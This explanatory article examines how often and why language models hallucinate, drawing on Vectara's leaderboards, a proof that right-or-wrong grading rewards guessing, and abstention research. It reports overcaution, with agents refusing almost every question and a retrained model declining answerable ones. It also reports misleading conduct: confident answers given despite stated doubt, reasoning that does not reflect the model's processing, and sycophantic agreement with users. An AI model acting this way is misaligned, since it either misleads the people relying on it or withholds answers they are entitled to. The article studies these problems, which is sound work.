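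In its earlier post, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara also had pairs of chatbots judge the same summaries. They put R1's rate at 3.1 to 4.4 percent and V3's at 2.0 to 3.0 percent, making R1 about one and a half times as bad as V3, where the detector had made it nearly four times as bad. They also reversed the order of OpenAI's models, giving o1 a lower rate than GPT-4o. The follow-up suggests that the benign cases help explain these differences, because chatbot judges mostly did not count true additions as hallucinations. On the 50 R1 summaries, a chatbot given a plain question about hallucinations agreed with the human readers only 14 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the detector.

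So 14.3 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often R1 strayed from the text, but a poor estimate of how often it told the reader something false. Weise and Metz nevertheless introduced the test as a measure of "how often chatbots veer from the truth".

A business may still want the stricter count. In another of Vectara's examples, a report said police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man at the scene. R1's summary said the plants were cannabis. Vectara treats this as correct, and it probably is, but a newspaper or a law firm would not want software to decide what a man had been growing when its source didn't say. Company documents are an even harder case, because they often differ from what is normal elsewhere. A support bot that fills a gap in the licence terms with the usual rule for such software will often be right, but when it is wrong, it will describe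 a policy that doesn't exist, as Cursor's bot did.

### How reliable is the detector?

Vectara is independent of OpenAI and DeepSeek, but it sells hallucination detection and correction, so it profits if people worry about hallucinations and trust its detector to find them. Its announcement of its newer leaderboard ends by offering both detection and correction. The April 2025 table also includes one of Vectara's own language models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, in fourth place out of more than 100. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, and the company published the summaries behind the original test so that others could check them.

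Several studies have compared the detector with human judgement. They mostly use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of clean ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50 percent. On the summaries in FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7 percent and the best of the other detectors, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.7. These were deliberately hard cases, on which popular detectors had disagreed, so the scores are weak evidence of how detectors perform on easy ones. People also found the cases hard to label. In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and even after discussion they often differed over what was benign.

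The detector does better on more ordinary collections of summaries. Tamber and colleagues tested the free version on four sets, and it scored between 53 and 77 percent, averaging 66. The strongest chatbot judges averaged up to 77 percent. When the same team gave a chatbot judge other summaries of the same article, in which people had already marked the errors, its score on the FaithBench cases rose to 84 percent. This method seems better where somebody can pay for the marking.

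Vectara employees co-wrote both of those papers. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), an outside test, reports a worse result for HHEM. Some of the summaries in the test contained errors that ChatGPT had written for it. HHEM caught 32 percent of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the rest.

False alarms can't be very common on Vectara's own texts, since one model scored as low as 0.7 percent. Missed errors are the bigger concern, and the R1 follow-up allows a rough estimate of how common they are. In each of the 50 pairs, the detector had passed exactly one summary, and it agreed with the human readers on 88 percent of R1's summaries and 70 percent of V3's. These figures are consistent only if the detector had passed between 40 and 46 of V3's summaries and the readers found something unsupported in about three in ten of those.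 The texts may be harder than average, since R1 had usually made errors on them. Even so, V3's true error rate was probably well above 3.9 percent, and the leading models' rates of 1 or 2 percent may also be too low.

Vectara's ranking of the models is more trustworthy than its percentages. Bao and colleagues ranked ten models by human labels, and their ranking largely matched Vectara's. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came fourth if only unwanted hallucinations counted and joint seventh if benign and doubtful ones counted too.

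### The harder test of late 2025

By the autumn of 2025 the leading models' scores had grown close, and Vectara replaced the test. The new one has more than 7,700 texts, some tens of thousands of words long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult, such as a page from a chip manual on how a device starts up. The new instructions forbid the model to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and limit the summary to a fifth of the original's length.

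Hallucination rates rose for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent.

These figures are not comparable with the old ones. A model that went from 1 percent in April 2025 to 10 percent that autumn did not necessarily get worse, because Vectara had changed the texts and the instructions, and models make more errors on long and difficult texts. Longer summaries also have more room for errors, and both tests count a summary as one failure however many errors it contains. Vectara keeps the new texts private, which prevents developers from training on them but means that outsiders can no longer check the flagged summaries.

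Comparisons within the new test are fair, and they support Weise and Metz better than the table they had. In April 2025, two prominent reasoning models did badly while others did very well. In the new test, several of the most capable reasoning models from different companies did worse than a small, cheap one. The results don't show that reasoning caused the difference, since these models also differ in size and training. They also don't show how many of the additions were benign, and the most capable models presumably know the most true things to add.

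Other tests rank the same models differently. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* compared 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese on both factual errors and departures from a given text, and ranked GPT-5 with reasoning first.

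## Why chatbots make things up, and whether they can stop

In 2023, The New York Times gave two reasons why chatbots make things up. The internet is full of falsehoods, so a model that learns from it repeats some of them. A model also writes by combining patterns from its training text in new ways, so it could produce a falsehood even if everything in that text were true.

Repetition may explain the Joyce and Lenin answer, if the rumour was already in print. It can't explain ChatGPT's 1956 headline, which was presumably nowhere in the training text. Only the other reason can explain that kind of error. The article gave no evidence for that reason, but there is now a mathematical proof of it.

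### Why accurate text is not enough

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published the proof in September 2025. A revised version appeared in Nature the following April, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The proof covers pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before it is trained to behave like an assistant.

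Suppose that every statement in the training text is true. Now imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones of the kind that text contains, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to sort them. A language model can take the quiz because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a cut-off count as valid and the rest as invalid, where the cut-off is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

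share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of quiz mistakes) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible falsehoods, so V/E is tiny when the falsehoods far outnumber the valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's output falls above the cut-off and how often real text does. Learning to predict text pushes this gap towards zero.

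Both kinds of quiz mistake lead to false output. If the model gives a falsehood a probability above the cut-off, it will produce that falsehood with at least that probability. If it puts true statements below the cut-off, it must still produce low-probability statements about as often as real text does, and nearly all the statements below the cut-off are false. The 2 is there because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz.

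Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that guesses one has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. OpenAI compares this to labelling photos of pets. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photo, however many photos it is trained on.

If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This prediction rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, not on models forgetting whatever they saw only once. A birdwatcher who sees many species only once has probably missed many others. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the text, many more probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess them.

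In one example from OpenAI's 2025 paper, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born.

An experiment on finished chatbots in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) supports the emphasis on rarely stated facts. It used 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things, such as little-cited papers and art in local galleries, and others about invented things. The models abstained more often on the invented things and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains just enough about obscure things to make a guess worthwhile. The Times's question about its archive also concerned an obscure but real fact.

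Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Working in steps helps when a model can work out the answer, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday.

### Did reinforcement learning make newer models worse?

The 2025 article suggested that reasoning models might do worse on facts because of how they are trained. It reported that AI companies had used up nearly all the English text on the internet and were relying more on reinforcement learning, which works well for mathematics and programming. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, said that systems trained this way "start focusing on one task" and "start forgetting about others".

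If the forgotten thing is facts, this fits o3 badly, because o3 recalled more of them than o1 on both of OpenAI's tests. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on an easier set of factual questions, TriviaQA. The result depended on how the developers had trained them. These are three of the pairs, with accuracy before and after:

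| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Worked examples only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models that went through both stages improved. Yao and colleagues examined how much training had changed the models' parameters and concluded that forgetting did not fully explain the declines. Some of the weaker models got stuck in loops or gave answers that didn't match their reasoning. Such a model may still have the fact but fail to give it. These figures measure accuracy, so they can't show which models misled people more.

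The evidence that models abstain less after training is stronger. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Every question came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, refusal rates on questions that had no answer had dropped sharply for all four models, to between 0 and 16 percent.

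Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refusals rose from 8 to 85 percent on unanswerable word problems and from 9 to 99 percent on factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by up to seven percentage points. The smallest model barely learned to refuse mathematics problems. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so Shi and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary factual questions the retrained model would needlessly decline.

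*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they came from. One of the two, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning, had no reinforcement learning of its own, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause. But when the researchers followed another model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training, abstention got worse after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

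So Perez-Beltrachini's account works better if the skill that fades is declining to answer, but even that skill doesn't always fade. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on artificial worlds whose true state the testers control, offers another counterexample. On its hardest grid-world settings, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated slightly less with reasoning (17.8 percent) than without (19.5 percent).

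The article also warned that a reasoning model risks a hallucination at every step and that the errors can compound. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2 percent chance of error, about a third of all chains would contain at least one error. But a later step can correct an earlier one. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) did report more false statements in the reasoning of models rewarded only for their final answers. If such errors usually accumulated, longer reasoning should produce worse answers, but it didn't on Fan and colleagues' legal questions. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate there was 46.4 percent with no reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent with a medium amount and 25.7 percent with a lot. Vectara's experiment with R1's reasoning also showed little sign of compounding.

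Some errors carry over from one reply to the next. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the earlier mistakes are part of the text the model is continuing.

Aryo Pradipta Gema, an AI researcher at Edinburgh and a fellow at Anthropic, told The Times that what a system says it is thinking "is not necessarily what it is thinking". This is a reason not to rely on the displayed steps to diagnose an error, but it doesn't explain why the answers are wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the research, lists this mismatch among the known faults of reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues found a related fault that readers can see for themselves, which is that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway.

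### Grading that rewards a guess

Pretraining makes errors likely, but companies could then train a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think companies do too little of this because of how the industry grades models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. The 2025 paper looked at ten popular tests, and nine graded this way. If developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, they will tend to choose the one that guesses.

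The proposed fix is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper printed 2, an error that the Nature version corrects.) A model with 80 percent confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Ordinary grading sets the threshold at 0, so a wrong answer loses no points.

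Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer chasing a high score would reject it. With the penalties stated, it improved the score every time. (With no penalty, the remedy picked the better answer instead of abstaining.)

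Telling a model the rules evidently doesn't replace training it to follow them. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering.

Training with such rewards is harder than it looks from the formula. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing led one set of search agents to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. If a right answer earned 1, refusing should have been the better choice only when the chance of being right was below 5 percent. This probably happened because the agents were usually wrong early in training, learned that refusing was safe, and stopped trying the answers that would have earned more.

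Weise and Metz wrote that it was "not entirely clear why" reasoning systems were making more errors. That was fair in May 2025, when OpenAI said it needed more research. By September, OpenAI was calling it a misconception that hallucinations are a mysterious glitch. The general mechanism is much clearer now, but pretraining and right-or-wrong grading apply to both o1 and o3, so they don't explain why o3 abstained so much less than o1. Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests a cause, but it used small models from other developers. No one has measured how much public test scores, as opposed to the rewards used in training, encourage guessing.

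### Will hallucinations never go away?

Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, told The Times that chatbots "will always hallucinate" and that the problem "will never go away". OpenAI disagrees, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its 2025 paper describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers questions using only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. According to OpenAI, errors are inevitable only for a pretrained model that closely matches its training text, and later training can make the model match that text less closely.

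The example proves the point, but the system it describes is hardly a chatbot. The hard part is abstaining on the right questions while still answering most of the others.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses "inevitable" to mean that every model must get something wrong. Its proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

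This proof is valid but has little bearing on questions about birthdays or court cases, because its "correct" answers are chosen to make the models fail, and "I don't know" counts as a failure. A more natural example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever finish. No algorithm can answer correctly for every program, so a model that must say yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. A model that may abstain can avoid these errors, and Mohsin and colleagues grant that refusing would show incompleteness instead. Their result rules out a model that answers everything correctly, which OpenAI doesn't claim is possible.

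In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a more direct rebuttal from December 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, only continues text and has no way to detect that it lacks a fact. They say better incentives can teach it to write "I don't know", but only as another pattern to imitate, and the model can't tell when that pattern applies. They call hallucination "inevitable" in the sense that a transformer on its own will always invent things where its training text is thin. Their solution is a separate program, a "Licensing Oracle", that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when the claim fails.

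They are right that incentives can't supply a birthday the model hasn't learned. But the claim that a model can't tell when to abstain is too strong. GPT-5-thinking-mini mostly declined SimpleQA questions that it would have got wrong. The models in Fan and colleagues' experiment also abstained more on invented items than on real ones, so they had some signal of their own ignorance, though a poor one.

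The Licensing Oracle also resembles OpenAI's database, since both avoid falsehoods by approving only what a store of facts contains and abstaining on everything else. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to credit the language model with abstaining.

Awadallah's prediction has held up so far for chatbots that take questions on any subject, although none of these arguments shows that it must come true. The penalty test is a good reason to expect it to hold for a while, since four leading models scored no higher than they would have by answering nothing, even when told the penalty for a mistake.

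### Human ratings and web search

The 2023 article described two main remedies. Testers rated ChatGPT's replies for usefulness and truthfulness, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model favour replies like the ones they rated highly. Microsoft and Google grounded their chatbots' replies in search results. Microsoft checked only a small portion of replies for accuracy, and only after users had received them.

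Ratings have helped most with falsehoods that people recognise. Chatbots trained on ratings repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to OpenAI's 2025 paper. This training is less suited to obscure facts, because a rater who doesn't look up a date can't tell whether it is right. Raters also prefer replies that agree with them, according to earlier research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026). So a chatbot that gives way when a user corrects it may just be agreeing.

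Web search has helped more. With it, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, close to the highest score possible given that some of the questions are faulty. Short questions with a single answer that can be found online are now mostly a solved problem.

*HalluHard* is much harder. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-ups in each conversation. The chatbots had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge searched for each source, read it in full where possible, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge graded each reply as a whole, looking for invented software packages and functions.

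| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported the 30 percent as "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases". That overstates the finding, because an unsupported claim can still be true, as the Illinois household figure in the 2025 article might be. The judge is also imperfect. In a check of about 120 claims, its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human readers 88 percent of the time.

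Search eliminated most invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell less, to 29.5 percent for Opus and 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The benefit also varied by subject, and search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases and Opus slightly worse on programming.

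Both models are now several releases old, and newer ones may do better. But even a chatbot that can search must either answer anyway or decline when the results don't contain the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a way to steer reasoning models towards abstaining on unanswerable questions with little effect on their accuracy elsewhere. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which gave models retrieved text, found a much larger loss of accuracy. After being trained to abstain, a small model correctly declined 89 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 36 percent. It also stopped attempting more than half of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on all the answerable ones fell from 49 to 23 percent. Before the training, it had correctly answered 43 percent of the answerable questions it now declined.
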